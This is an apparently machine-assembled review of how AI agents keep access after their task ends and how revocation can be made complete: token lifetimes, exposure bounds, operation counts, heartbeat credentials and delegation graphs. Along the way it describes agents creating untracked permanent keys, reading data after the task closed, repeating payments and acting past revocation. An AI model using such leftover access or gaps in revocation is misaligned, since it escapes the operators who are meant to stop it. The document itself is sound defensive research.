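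Other examples are a sharing link that opens a folder for anyone who has it, a separate login for a second agent, and a subscription that sends every new file to an outside address. A token obtained through an exchange can also count if its lifetime starts over. A scheduled job counts only if it has its own credential, because a timer that just starts the assistant every Monday gives no access once the assistant's grant is gone. Copies of data don't count either, because an old summary can't open the folder, though it may still contain salary figures.

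The lead approved a permission that let the assistant create keys, so the February key was within scope, but she may not have known that it would be permanent. The key may also be hard to trace. Surapani and colleagues warn that when unregistered agents use shared keys, the services they call may see only a generic key, so nobody can tell who was responsible. Similarly, the dashboard's requests to the file service may not show that the assistant created the key.

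Researchers have paid less attention to access left over from a task than to what agents remember. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count memory, credentials, permissions, triggers and outside commitments as state that can survive a task and authorize later actions. They note that a cached credential can give access long after the user meant that access to end. The 435 works they classified focused more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up.

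Derived credentials can be made to stop working when their source does. In Microsoft's 2017 description, a refresh token obtained with a password and any further refresh tokens derived from it stay tied to that password, and all of them stop working if the user changes the password or it expires. Revoking the dashboard's key along with the grant would require a similar record of where the key came from.

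### Authorization decay

Surapani and colleagues call it "authorization decay" when authority that was once valid becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work goes on. This can happen when the task is complete, the user has changed her instructions, the data has become more sensitive or something has corrupted the agent's context. Expiry solves only part of the problem, because a token can outlast the task or expire halfway through it. If it expires halfway through, the agent has to get a new authorization, which may no longer reflect the original purpose.

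They list seven facts about time that should be included in the context when deciding on an agent's request. The table shows them for the assistant's run on 15 June.

| Fact | Value on 15 June | Would it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Token lifetime | One hour, just issued | No |
| Task lifetime | Ended on 29 May | Yes, if someone recorded the end |
| Approval time | 12 January, 154 days ago | Only if there is a maximum age |
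| Last policy check | That morning's refresh | Only if the policy covers closed projects or payroll data |
| Workflow state | Project closed | Yes, if the server can see it |
| Execution count | 23rd run | Only if there is a maximum number |
| Revocation status | Not revoked | No |

An ordinary authorization server records when it issued the token, when the user approved the grant and whether anyone has revoked it, but none of these facts stops the run by itself. The two facts that clearly would stop it are probably in a project tracker, which the server would not normally check.

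The seven facts in the list also leave out changes in the data's sensitivity, which Surapani and colleagues include in their definition of decay. The list doesn't cover whether the approver still has the right to approve, or which other credentials the agent has created. It comes from a narrative review of 89 sources and is based on two of them, Tallam's paper and a draft on authentication for AI agents. The list is a reasonable checklist, but the review includes no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that systems using it make fewer mistakes.

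The timing of the check also matters. Tallam distinguishes checks at the start of a workflow, at each access to data and before delivery of the result. If each Monday's run counts as a workflow, a check at the start could find that the project had closed, but would miss payroll files that arrived during the run. A check at each access could block those files if someone had marked them as restricted, but it might stop the assistant halfway through a summary. A check before delivery would let the assistant read the files but keep the result from the team. Tallam favours checks at each access by default, but leaves the choice to each organization's policy.

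### Did the user consent to renewal?

A good objection to this argument is that a weekly assistant is useful because it works while its user is busy elsewhere, and the lead knew that when she approved it. If she granted the "offline_access" permission, each refresh carries out a decision she already made, and calling it an extension without consent makes little sense.

How far renewal exceeds what a person approved depends partly on what the consent screen says. Microsoft's describes the permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". A user who accepts this has agreed to continuing access, but the description doesn't say for how long. Microsoft gives the typical refresh token lifetime, 90 days, in its documentation for developers. It also says that the line currently appears on all its consent pages, even for types of login that provide no refresh token. A user therefore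 can't tell from the line whether an application will lose access within an hour or keep it for years.

The wording is also unclear about which data it covers. "Data you have given it access to" could mean the folder, including files added later, or only the files that were there in January. I doubt many people consider the difference before they click.

A server could prompt the user to set how long an authorization lasts. Watson's draft mentions that a user may choose to limit this time, especially if the data is sensitive or the user isn't sure how long they will use the application. He suggests that fear of interrupting the service may have discouraged providers from offering the choice.

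In a company, the person whose data the agent reads may never have seen a consent screen. Microsoft's platform prompts a user only if neither the user nor an administrator has already approved the permissions, according to its guide to consent for developers. An administrator can approve an application for the whole organization, and users then get no prompt, according to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. Only an administrator can approve some permissions, such as reading every user's full profile.

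The access may still be legitimate. The company is normally entitled to decide who reads its project folders, and an administrator may be the right person to make that decision. But then it is wrong to say the lead consented, and the administrator may have approved the assistant as a product without knowing about this project. Whether the June run is acceptable depends on the company's policy. If the policy allows assistants to work on a project only until it closes, the last three runs violated it.

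The approver's own rights can also end. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper about who should control automated use of an account, defines an agent's authority as derived from the user's. The user must be able to revoke that authority, and it cannot exceed what she may do herself. Under this definition, if the lead moves to another team on 1 June and loses access to the folder, her consent in January does not authorize the agent to read it on 15 June.

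The file service determines whether the assistant loses access. If the service checks the lead's current permissions at each request, the assistant's requests fail from 1 June, although its refreshes may still succeed. If it checks only the scope in the token, the assistant can keep reading a folder that the lead can no longer open. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a hypothetical audit in which an agent read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the employee left on day 30. The only explanation given is that the token was valid for 90 days. That explains why the request succeeded, but it doesn't show that anyone still wanted the agent to read the data or had the right to allow it.

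The objection is strongest for a service meant to run indefinitely, such as a calendar sync or a nightly backup. If the screen shows that access continues until the user turns it off, she can easily find the switch, and she still has the right to the data, then renewal does what she asked. The same reasoning can justify access to new files, since anyone who sets up a backup expects it to include tomorrow's documents. The objection is much weaker for a task with an obvious end, and it doesn't apply to a permanent key that the user never knew about.

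For the assistant, the objection succeeds for the first 14 of the 23 runs, up to 13 April, because they are well within what the lead wanted. For the next six, from 20 April to 25 May, it succeeds for the project documents, but it covers payroll only if she agreed to future files of any kind. The last three runs come after the project closed, so an approval to summarise that project doesn't cover them. The dashboard's key is a separate case, because it would have kept working even if the lead had withdrawn her consent to renewal on any of those Mondays.

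## How much an agent can do before its token expires

Suppose the project lead revokes the assistant's grant halfway through a run. If the file service doesn't check for revocations, the assistant can keep reading files until its current access token expires. How much it reads depends on how fast it works and how long the token has left.

### The exposure bound

If an agent makes v calls per second and its token has T seconds left when someone revokes its access, the agent can make at most v × T more calls. In the earlier example, the user revoked the invoice agent's access eight minutes before its token expired, so T is 480 seconds. At one call every five seconds, the agent can make 96 more calls, and at 100 calls per second it can make 48,000.

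The worst case is a revocation just after a renewal, when the time left on the token, T, equals its full lifetime, L. If revocation is equally likely at any moment of the token's life, T averages L/2, so an agent that makes calls at rate v can make v × L/2 more on average before the token expires. For a one-hour token, that is half an hour of calls.

This average applies only if the agent has a live token when the user revokes access. The invoice agent has one for only 50 minutes a day, so if the user revokes access in the evening, it has no live token to use. But people often revoke access because they have seen an agent misbehave, and at that point the agent is probably running.

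The bound also leaves out everything the agent did before the revocation. If the user takes an hour to notice a problem, cutting the token lifetime from one hour to five minutes reduces the worst-case total from 120 minutes to 65.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that Microsoft's login service usually applies its access policies only when it issues a token. As a result, Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react when a user's account is deleted, according to Microsoft.

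### How fast agents make calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that speed should count as a security property in its own right. In a 60-second window, a person making about one request per second could make 60 unauthorized calls. An agent making 100 calls per second could make 6,000, and a system making 10,000 per second could make 600,000.

Agents that choose each call with a language model are usually much slower. The experiments in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limited each run to 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. A run that reached both limits would average about 0.19 calls a second, though this rate comes from configured limits, not measurement. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) measured two agents scheduling a meeting and found that the language model took 50 seconds and the network took 0.8. At 0.19 calls a second, an agent with a 60-second token could make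 11 calls after revocation, rather than 6,000.

However, an agent can also write and run a script that doesn't wait for the model between calls, and a thief who has copied the token doesn't wait either. The safe value for v is therefore the highest rate the service accepts, which its operator can set with a rate limit.

### Four ways to end access

Parakhin compares a token to the copy of data that a processor keeps in its own fast memory, or cache. The token is a copy of a permission as it stood when the server issued it. A revocation changes the original, and the copy becomes stale. Chip designers have several methods for dealing with stale copies, and he adapts four of them to agents:

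| Strategy | How the agent loses access | Most operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The server tells every agent that holds the credential | v × network delay |
| Check on use | The agent asks about the credential's status at set intervals | v × (network delay + check interval) |
| Timed lease | The credential expires | v × lifetime |
| Fixed count | The agent must get a new credential after n operations | n |

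In his simulations, "check on use" resembles introspection with a cached answer that the agent updates from time to time, so despite its name, it does not involve a check at every use.

A fixed operation count limits what an agent can do after its access is revoked, however fast it runs. Suppose a credential allows 50 operations, and the agent has used 30 when the user revokes its access. It can do 20 more before it has to go back to the authorization server, which refuses to renew the credential. A faster agent would use those 20 sooner but would get no more. In general, if a credential allows n operations and the agent has used k, it can do n − k more, which is never more than n.

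The idea of limiting how many operations an access token allows is older than AI agents. Lodderstedt (2013) mentioned it in *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) revived it on the grounds that expiry times suit fast agents badly and that nobody can yet guarantee timely revocation across a whole system. Parakhin adds the simulations and the link to processor caches.

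### The simulated results

The simulator counts time in ticks, which have no fixed length. In the main scenario, one agent updates customer records at 100 operations per tick, and the server revokes its credential at tick 0. The network delay is 5 ticks, the check interval is 23 ticks, the lease is 60 ticks, and the count limit is 50. In the second scenario, access is revoked along a chain of agents that process payments. In the third, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and a monitor that scores its behavior triggers the revocation. The table gives the mean number of unauthorized operations over ten runs.

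| Strategy | Customer records | Payment chain | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Check on use | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Timed lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Fixed count | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

Parakhin stresses the 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 in the first scenario and the 184-fold gap between 2,950.8 and 16.0 in the third, but both gaps depend heavily on the settings.

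Nothing in the customer-records scenario is random, so all ten runs gave identical results. The simulator in effect multiplied its inputs, so its agreement with the formulas shows only that the code follows them. The agreement is also imperfect. For check on use, Parakhin calculates a bound of 2,400 using a network delay of one tick, but the scenario sets a delay of five ticks, which would give 2,800.

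The 120-fold gap is v × lifetime / n. At one operation per tick, the same lease would allow 60 operations and the count limit would allow 50. Below about 0.83 operations per tick, the lease allows fewer operations than the count limit. If a tick is one second, an agent making 0.19 calls a second could make 11 more calls under the 60-second lease, but up to 50 under the count limit.

In the low-speed payment chain, each agent had an even chance of acting in any tick, and the revocation came 20 ticks before the leases expired. The lease did slightly better than the count limit, whose results varied the most from run to run. The count limit applies to each credential separately, so three agents limited to 60 operations each could perform 180 in total. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that revoking the first credential may leave delegated work running.

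In the anomaly scenario, the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not have expired. The 2,950.8 operations are just 12 per tick for the 246 or so ticks that remained. A 60-tick lease would have allowed at most 720 operations. The timing of the revocation favored the count limit. By rough arithmetic, the agent had already used 83 of its 100 operations, and a revocation just after a renewal could have allowed 100.

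Check on use beat the count limit here, with 10.8 operations against 16.0. Parakhin rightly concludes that the strategies have no fixed ranking, but this result also needs some caution. The agent learned of the revocation after 1.9 ticks on average, which is too soon for an answer that had to cross a network with the scenario's delay of 10.

Parakhin works at Okta, and hipvlady's code page for *The Bureaucracy of Speed* mentions a commercial implementation in separate development. His employer is a reason to look closely at the settings behind the two headline gaps, but not to reject the bound, since the code is public and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

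His conclusion that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials is too strong, because a rate limit and a short lifetime together also cap the number of calls. A count limit with no expiry time would let a thief who steals a token with 30 operations left use them a year later. If a token has both a count limit and an expiry time, the exposure is n or v × T, whichever is smaller. Access tokens in SAGA, a system that controls which agents may contact each other, have both.

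### What a count limit leaves open

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. A compromised agent could ignore the count. In SAGA, the agent that receives the requests keeps the count and rejects any request over the quota.

A limit on the number of operations is easy to enforce when only one service accepts the token. If several services accept it, they need a shared counter, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it must happen in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can both take the last item. But a service that checks a shared record on every call could also look up revocations there and stop the agent at once instead of after n operations. A count limit therefore helps most where one service can keep the count locally.

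A count limit also doesn't cap the total number of operations while the grant is valid, because the agent can renew its credential and get another n. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The agent makes the transfer with a single-use token, but the acknowledgement is lost. When the agent tries again, the issuer replaces the spent token with a new one, and the user pays twice.

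The study tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome uncertain in four ways. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. Every run had an uncertain outcome by design, so these rates don't measure how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use. Single-use tokens did not protect against the repeats, because an issuer that tracked only token identifiers gave out a new token for every repeated request.

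The proposed remedy is for the issuer to keep a lasting record that ties the user's confirmation to an exact action and a set number of uses. Any new token draws on the same record. Using the record took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action, but it can't prevent a double payment on its own. The payment service must also recognize a repeated request by its identifier and return the earlier result.

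The biggest weakness of counting operations is that it treats them all alike. One permitted deletion can do more harm than thousands of reads, as the PocketOS case suggests. Parakhin acknowledges that his bound limits the number of operations, not their impact, and that an attacker could choose the n most damaging ones. A design in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead gives each action a token with a maximum cost, a reference to a budget and an expiry time. If conditions have changed since the quote and the action now needs a reserve above that maximum, the agent can't use the token. This limits consequences directly, but only if somebody can price each action sensibly beforehand.

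### The costs of short lifetimes

The bound seems to favor the shortest possible lifetime. But shorter lifetimes mean more renewals, and each renewal can fail.

Scalekit's *Managing OAuth Token Refresh for Long-Running Agents* compares typical access token lifetimes (30 minutes at HubSpot, an hour at Google and 15 minutes to two hours at Salesforce) with agent runs of 6 to 24 hours. It warns that the failures are often silent. An expired token may produce an empty result, which the model takes to mean there is no data, or stop an update halfway through. Scalekit sells software for this problem and gives no failure rates, though the mechanism is plausible. tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task* (2026) describes a run that fails on step 27 of 40 because nobody connected the refresh code to the tool the agent was using.

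A six-hour run needs 5 renewals with one-hour tokens and 71 with five-minute tokens. If each renewal independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, about 0.5% of runs would have a failed renewal with one-hour tokens and about 7% with five-minute tokens.

Good software avoids most of these interruptions. IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for running agents, checks the access token at each tool call, refreshes it if necessary and retries the call without asking the user. Retrying is safe when the service rejected the first attempt because the token had expired, since the action was never carried out, but retrying after a timeout may repeat an action that already went through.

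Short lifetimes also make agents depend more on the authorization server. If the server is down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access. With one-hour tokens and evenly spread renewals, only about one in six does. According to Lodderstedt's 2013 threat model, short lifetimes also require the clocks of the authorization server and the resource server to be more closely synchronized.

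The average refresh load is the number of active agents divided by the token lifetime. Ten thousand agents make about 33 refreshes a second with five-minute tokens and about 3 with one-hour tokens. A server can probably handle either average, but not necessarily the peaks. If a schedule starts all ten thousand agents at 09:00, their five-minute tokens all expire at 09:05, and the server may get ten thousand requests at once. If each agent instead refreshes at a random moment shortly before its token expires, the requests spread out.

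Count limits create a renewal load that grows with agent speed. An agent that makes 100 calls a second and needs a new credential every 50 calls renews twice a second, so ten thousand such agents would make 20,000 renewals a second. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% because one operation in 50 requires a renewal, but the share of time lost can be much higher. If a renewal takes one tick, as he assumes, his fast agent would work for half a tick and then wait for one, losing two-thirds of its speed unless it renews in advance.

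For slow agents, the overhead is small. Syros and colleagues model it as one trip to the central server, plus about 7 milliseconds of cryptography, for every quota of requests. With a quota of ten, this added 0.165 seconds to an expenses task in which the model took 26.9 seconds. A larger quota reduces the overhead but lets a compromised agent make more requests before its next check.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens with forced refresh as a simple way to revoke access, which can work if transactions finish quickly. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation instead notifies services of events such as a deleted account, and access tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours rather than the default of one hour. Microsoft says that this makes applications more stable without weakening security. It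 also says in its Power Platform documentation that fewer refreshes make the services more resilient.

This depends on the notice arriving. Microsoft has said the notice can take up to 15 minutes, longer than the life of a five-minute token. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a notice never reached a service, an agent making 0.19 calls a second could make about 19,200 calls in 28 hours.

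### When a thief has the refresh token

The v × T bound assumes that nobody can renew the access token after someone discovers the theft or misuse. Until then, a thief with the refresh token can renew it as often as the agent could.

Suppose a thief copies a refresh token at 09:00 on Monday, reuse detection doesn't catch it, and the user revokes the grant at 09:00 on Thursday. With one-hour access tokens, the thief may keep access until 10:00 on Thursday, 73 hours after the theft. With five-minute tokens, the thief may keep access until 09:05, which is only 55 minutes less. The thief has to refresh about 864 times instead of 72, but a script can easily do that.

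A short access token lifetime helps much more when only the access token leaks, for example through a log at the mail service, which never receives the refresh token. Limiting the damage from a stolen refresh token requires measures that apply to that token, such as rotation, key binding and an absolute lifetime.

### Choosing lifetimes for a reader and a payer

Suppose a company runs two agents. The first reads product manuals six hours a day to answer questions from support staff. The second pays about 40 approved invoices a day, each for up to $500. Lodderstedt's threat model suggests access tokens that last hours for low-risk reading and minutes for payments, which is a reasonable starting point.

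The company decides it can tolerate up to 1,000 reads by the reader agent after a revocation. The service that holds the manuals accepts one call per second from each agent, so the token lifetime T can be at most 1,000 seconds. A 15-minute token allows 900 reads in the worst case and 450 on average. If the manuals are open to all staff anyway, a one-hour token would be acceptable, and fewer agents would stop in an outage. The calculation would be wrong if a single call could export the whole library, so the service must also limit how much each call returns.

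The same calculation gives no practical lifetime for the agent that makes payments, because the company can tolerate only one wrong payment. At one call per second, a five-minute token allows 300 payments, worth $150,000, and a 30-second token still allows 30, worth $15,000.

Each payment token covers one invoice, with the payee and amount fixed. The authorization server issues the token only if the invoice is on the approved list and unpaid, and the payment service checks with that server before paying. Retries use the invoice number as their identifier, so a lost acknowledgement doesn't cause a second payment. The agent has no refresh token for payments, because each invoice needs its own decision.

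| Setting | Reader | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | 15 minutes | 2 minutes, for one payment |
| Status check at the service | None | Before every payment |
| Renewal | Refresh token with a 4-day idle timeout and a 90-day absolute lifetime | New request for each approved invoice |
| Most that can happen after revocation | 900 reads | Completion of a payment already in progress |
| Tokens issued per second to 10,000 such agents | About 11 while they run | About 5, averaged over the day |
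| Authorization server down for ten minutes | About two-thirds of agents lose access | Payments wait |

The stricter credential puts less load on the server because payments are rare, and an invoice can usually wait ten minutes. Its weak point is a payment whose outcome is unknown when the revocation arrives. Until the bank confirms whether the money has left, the company should keep that $500 reserved in its budget and should not retry the payment under a new identifier.

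## Models of revocation when an agent has delegated its work

The payment agent works alone, so at most one payment is in progress when its access ends. An agent that has handed work to other programs can leave much more running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, begins with a case in which an operator takes every normal step to stop an agent, but the agent's work still has an effect afterwards.

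Suppose a sales lead authorizes an agent to arrange a conference trip. The agent reserves ten hotel rooms and queues a message asking a booking worker, a program on another machine, to confirm them. At 14:00 the lead calls off the trip. She cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and checks that the agent's process has ended. At 14:03 the booking worker takes the message from the queue and confirms the rooms, and the company has to pay for them.

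All three of her steps succeeded, but none of them affected the queued message. In both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out, and it doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. Revocation under RFC 7009 invalidates a token, but the queue had already accepted the message and nothing checked the token again. Ending a local process doesn't affect other machines. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* likewise concludes that checking the call that starts a task can't determine what happens to the parts that are delegated or delayed.

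She can't simply shut down the booking worker either, because it also books trips for a marketing lead, who approved it separately.

### Closing every path from one approval

Zhu and Wang call their goal "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original approval, here the sales lead's. It is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new effect, although other work may continue. Their protocol gets there in five steps:

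1. A central ledger permanently retires the sales lead's approval. In the same step, it fixes the list of services to contact and the list of messages in transit.
2. The issuer stops creating, passing on or enlarging any authority that depends on the retired approval. Existing credentials and tasks still work at this point.
3. Each service puts up a barrier at the last point where it can prevent an effect. It rejects any later attempt that depends on the retired approval, and writes a receipt for each one that it accepted earlier.
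4. The services account for every message in transit. Each message must end in exactly one way: a known task accepts it, a barrier rejects it, or it expires.
5. A verifier combines signed reports from all the services and returns a verdict.

Suppose the hotel's barrier takes effect at 14:00:20. A confirmation made at 14:00:10 stands and has a receipt, but one attempted at 14:03 fails. The protocol does not undo the earlier confirmation, so someone still has to cancel those rooms.

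Step 4 is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still in transit between them. The protocol matches individual message identifiers instead of comparing totals because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total correct.

The verdict is "Quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. It is "Not-Quiescent" if there is proof of a remaining problem, such as a live task or an unaccounted-for message, and "Indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting alone never changes either of these verdicts to "Quiescent".

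Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 scenarios, and all 17 had the outcome they had registered. The most informative runs used the same scheduled effect. It went through in both runs with cancellation alone, and also when the ledger retired the approval but the service had no barrier. With the barrier in place, the service rejected the effect in both runs. The barrier also held after a restart and against a process that had opened the ledger before the retirement.

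A separately written checker agreed on all 17 records and rejected all 44 altered records, even though the testers had recalculated the hashes so that a simple integrity check would miss the changes. These results show that the program follows the protocol in scenarios its designers chose. The tests used local stand-ins instead of a real hotel, queue provider or MCP server, so they don't show how many real services could provide such a barrier.

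The proof depends on eleven assumptions, two of which are needed only to guarantee that the protocol eventually finishes. The most demanding is that the ledger lists every path from the approval to an effect. If a listed service can't supply evidence, the verifier returns Indeterminate, which is safe. A missing path is more dangerous, because the verifier can then return Quiescent while an effect is still possible. The API key that the project assistant made for its dashboard could easily be missing because nobody recorded it.

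Careful modelers can miss paths in real software too. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studв Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on servers called brokers. Its first model counted a revocation as complete once every broker had deleted the access rule. Santos-Grueiro then paused a request just after Kafka had authorized it. When the request resumed, it still added its message, even though the revocation was complete by the model's definition. The model missed this because it ended at the authorization check and left out the later write.

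His fix, called Effect Fence, blocks new use of the revoked authority and reports completion only after earlier requests have finished. It closed this path in a test deployment without blocking unrelated requests, though only for one kind of write and a fixed set of brokers. He found a closer match to the hotel booking in NATS, another messaging system. NATS can report no stored or pending messages even though a worker that has already received a message can still publish a result.

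### Credentials that need a live parent

A barrier works only if notice of the revocation reaches the service. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to stop delegated agents without sending that notice. In its example, a coding assistant has 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. If the operator shuts down the assistant partway through, the sub-agents can keep changing code until their tokens expire.

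In one design, the parent agent signs a short statement, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals and sends it to its child agents. To use a service, a child must sign a fresh challenge from the service with its own key and include a recent heartbeat. The service checks both signatures and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It does this with a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't need to connect to a central server. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the children's credentials soon stop working.

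Three quantities determine how long a cut-off child can survive. The heartbeat interval is Δh, the longest heartbeat age that a service accepts is Wmax, and the allowance for clock error is ε. The bound is:

survival time ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds and gives a worst case of 40 seconds, which implies a window of about 30 seconds. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 14:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterward. The heartbeat contains the number of its ten-second interval, not the exact time. If the service counts the heartbeat's age from the end of that interval, the 30 seconds start at 14:00:10, and the child can use the heartbeat until 14:00:40. If the operator instead stops the parent at 14:00:09, just before the next heartbeat, the child has 31 seconds left. If the service's clock is two seconds slow, the child gets two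 more seconds in either case.

Under the v × T bound, an agent that makes 100 calls a second could still make 4,000 calls in 40 seconds, while one that makes 0.19 calls a second could make seven or eight. Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the survival time 90-fold compared with OAuth, which matches the ratio of a one-hour token to 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute token, the reduction would be 7.5-fold. His comparison with other methods lists a survival time of 5 to 30 seconds, which is shorter than the worst case for the setting he recommends.

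He tested the design with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A revocation reached 49 agents on four levels within the calculated time. In a test where injected instructions got past the application's own safeguards, no tool calls succeeded after revocation. This is plausible because the check happens outside the language model and no prompt can produce a valid signature. The method added 0.71% to total tool-call time.

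The guarantee depends heavily on the parent's heartbeat key staying secret. A thief who copies the key can sign heartbeats until the services receive a network message revoking it. Deochake therefore requires the parent to keep the key in secure hardware. The design also doesn't detect misbehavior, so the guarantee applies only after somebody notices the problem and stops the parent.

Heartbeats can also stop healthy agents. If a network fault separates a parent from its children, services reject the children as they would after a revocation. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes, preparing some in advance and allowing a grace period. He reports that these measures reduce false rejections to 0.01% even with extreme packet loss. But a grace period gives a cut-off child more time, so an operator has to include it in the survival time.

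Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, handle offline agents differently. A child that was offline during a revocation may keep an old grant, and one of its descendants may present that grant much later. Their design therefore checks every protected action against the current list of revoked ancestors, so the descendant's next attempt fails. This can be faster than waiting for a heartbeat to expire, but if the current list is unavailable, the action must wait or fail. With heartbeats, a service can decide by itself, but a revocation may not take effect until the heartbeat expires.

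A heartbeat would stop the hotel booking only if the hotel or the booking worker checked it when confirming the rooms. If only the queue checked it, when accepting the message at 13:58, the worker could still confirm the rooms at 14:03.

### One worker with two approvers

The booking worker should lose the sales lead's approval and keep the marketing lead's. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access when someone withdraws one approval. They draw approvals as arrows from people or agents to the agents they authorize. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. After a withdrawal, the agents that should lose authority are:

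agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

If the sales lead withdraws her approval, the booking worker keeps its authority because it still has a chain of approval from the marketing lead. The sub-agent that the worker uses to compare hotel prices keeps its authority for the same reason. A system that cancels everything downstream of the withdrawn approval would stop both, and the marketing lead would lose a service she had approved.

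The opposite mistake happens when an approval crosses company boundaries. Suppose the sales agent authorizes a worker that only it uses, and the worker authorizes an agent at a travel agency. If the company's system removes only the agents in its own records, it stops the worker but not the agency's agent, even though that agent has no other approval.

When two leads withdraw their approvals at the same time, the system has to remove both approval arrows before checking which agents are still reachable. If both withdraw at 14:00 and the system calculates each withdrawal separately from the same starting records, each calculation still includes the other lead's approval, so the system removes nothing.

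Liu, Yu and Jiang tested their rule on workflows built with LangGraph, an agent framework. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and in 13 of those combinations at least one agent had more than one approver. In 320 cases, canceling everything downstream of the revoked approval would have stopped a shared agent that still had a valid approval. Their rule preserved the agent's access in all 320. These were test workflows, so the figures don't measure how common shared agents are in companies.

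The rule fits the booking worker because either lead can authorize it alone. It would be wrong for a payment that needs both signatures, because one withdrawal should be enough to stop the payment. VERA also does not describe how the withdrawal reaches each service.

A worker may be allowed to continue even when some of the work it has already accepted should fail. In Zhu and Wang's quiescence protocol, the hotel message stays tied to the approval under which the sales agent created it. The system can move the message to the marketing lead's approval only if that approval independently covers exactly the same operation, and it must make the switch in one recorded step. The marketing lead approved bookings only for her own team, so the sales message should fail while the worker continues booking her team's trips.

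Some designs avoid this problem by giving each agent a single parent. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, a child's credential cannot outlast its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential invalidates every credential below it. This model is simpler to enforce and works well for a temporary sub-agent with one job. But if the sales agent were the booking worker's parent, revoking the sales agent's credential would also stop the worker's bookings for marketing.

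To apply VERA's rule, a system must record who granted each permission to whom, not just which permissions each agent has now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows this with two companies whose current permissions look identical. In the first, the organization authorizes agent 1, which authorizes agent 2 to export data. In the second, the organization has also authorized agent 2 directly. If the organization revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 should lose access in the first company and keep it in the second.

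Choi and colleagues calculate how much information a system must store to make such decisions correctly. For 50 agents and one permission, a system without revocation needs 50 yes-or-no facts, one per agent. With revocation, there can be at least 1,225 more facts that don't affect any agent's current access but may determine which agents keep it later. A database can easily store that many facts, but a language model's summary of past events may omit one that a later decision depends on.

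One test used pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. A pair counted only if the model got both cases right, so a model that always refused would score zero. Four open-weight models got 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right when they had only extracts of past events limited to 256 tokens (units of text), and 15 or 16 when they also received the correct decision from a trusted source. The very short extracts make this a harsh test, but the result is still a good reason to keep the record of grants outside the agent and have the service check it.

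### When a revocation counts as done

Even if a system correctly works out who should lose access, it may report success too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study gateways, which are servers that check an agent's tool calls before passing them on. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
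| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied the revocation and issued a receipt |
| C5 | No prohibited effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

A revocation counts as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. Stages C1 to C3 show progress, but they look the same whether every gateway later applies the revocation or one never receives it.

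The main experiment used 16 cloud machines with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The experimenters blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through 112 of the 225 test calls, and all 112 took effect. The same number got through in each of 30 rounds and again in a second deployment. When the revocations reached all the gateways, no calls got through.

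The failure share was about 50% because the experimenters had assigned 112 calls to the blocked half, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows that gateways can still accept the old authority even when a revocation notice has been stored.

Another test used an agent that could choose its next call after seeing each result. With working gateways, the agent attempted 31 calls after the revocation, and all of them failed. With the fault, 344 calls got through, and 145 of them changed files or database records.

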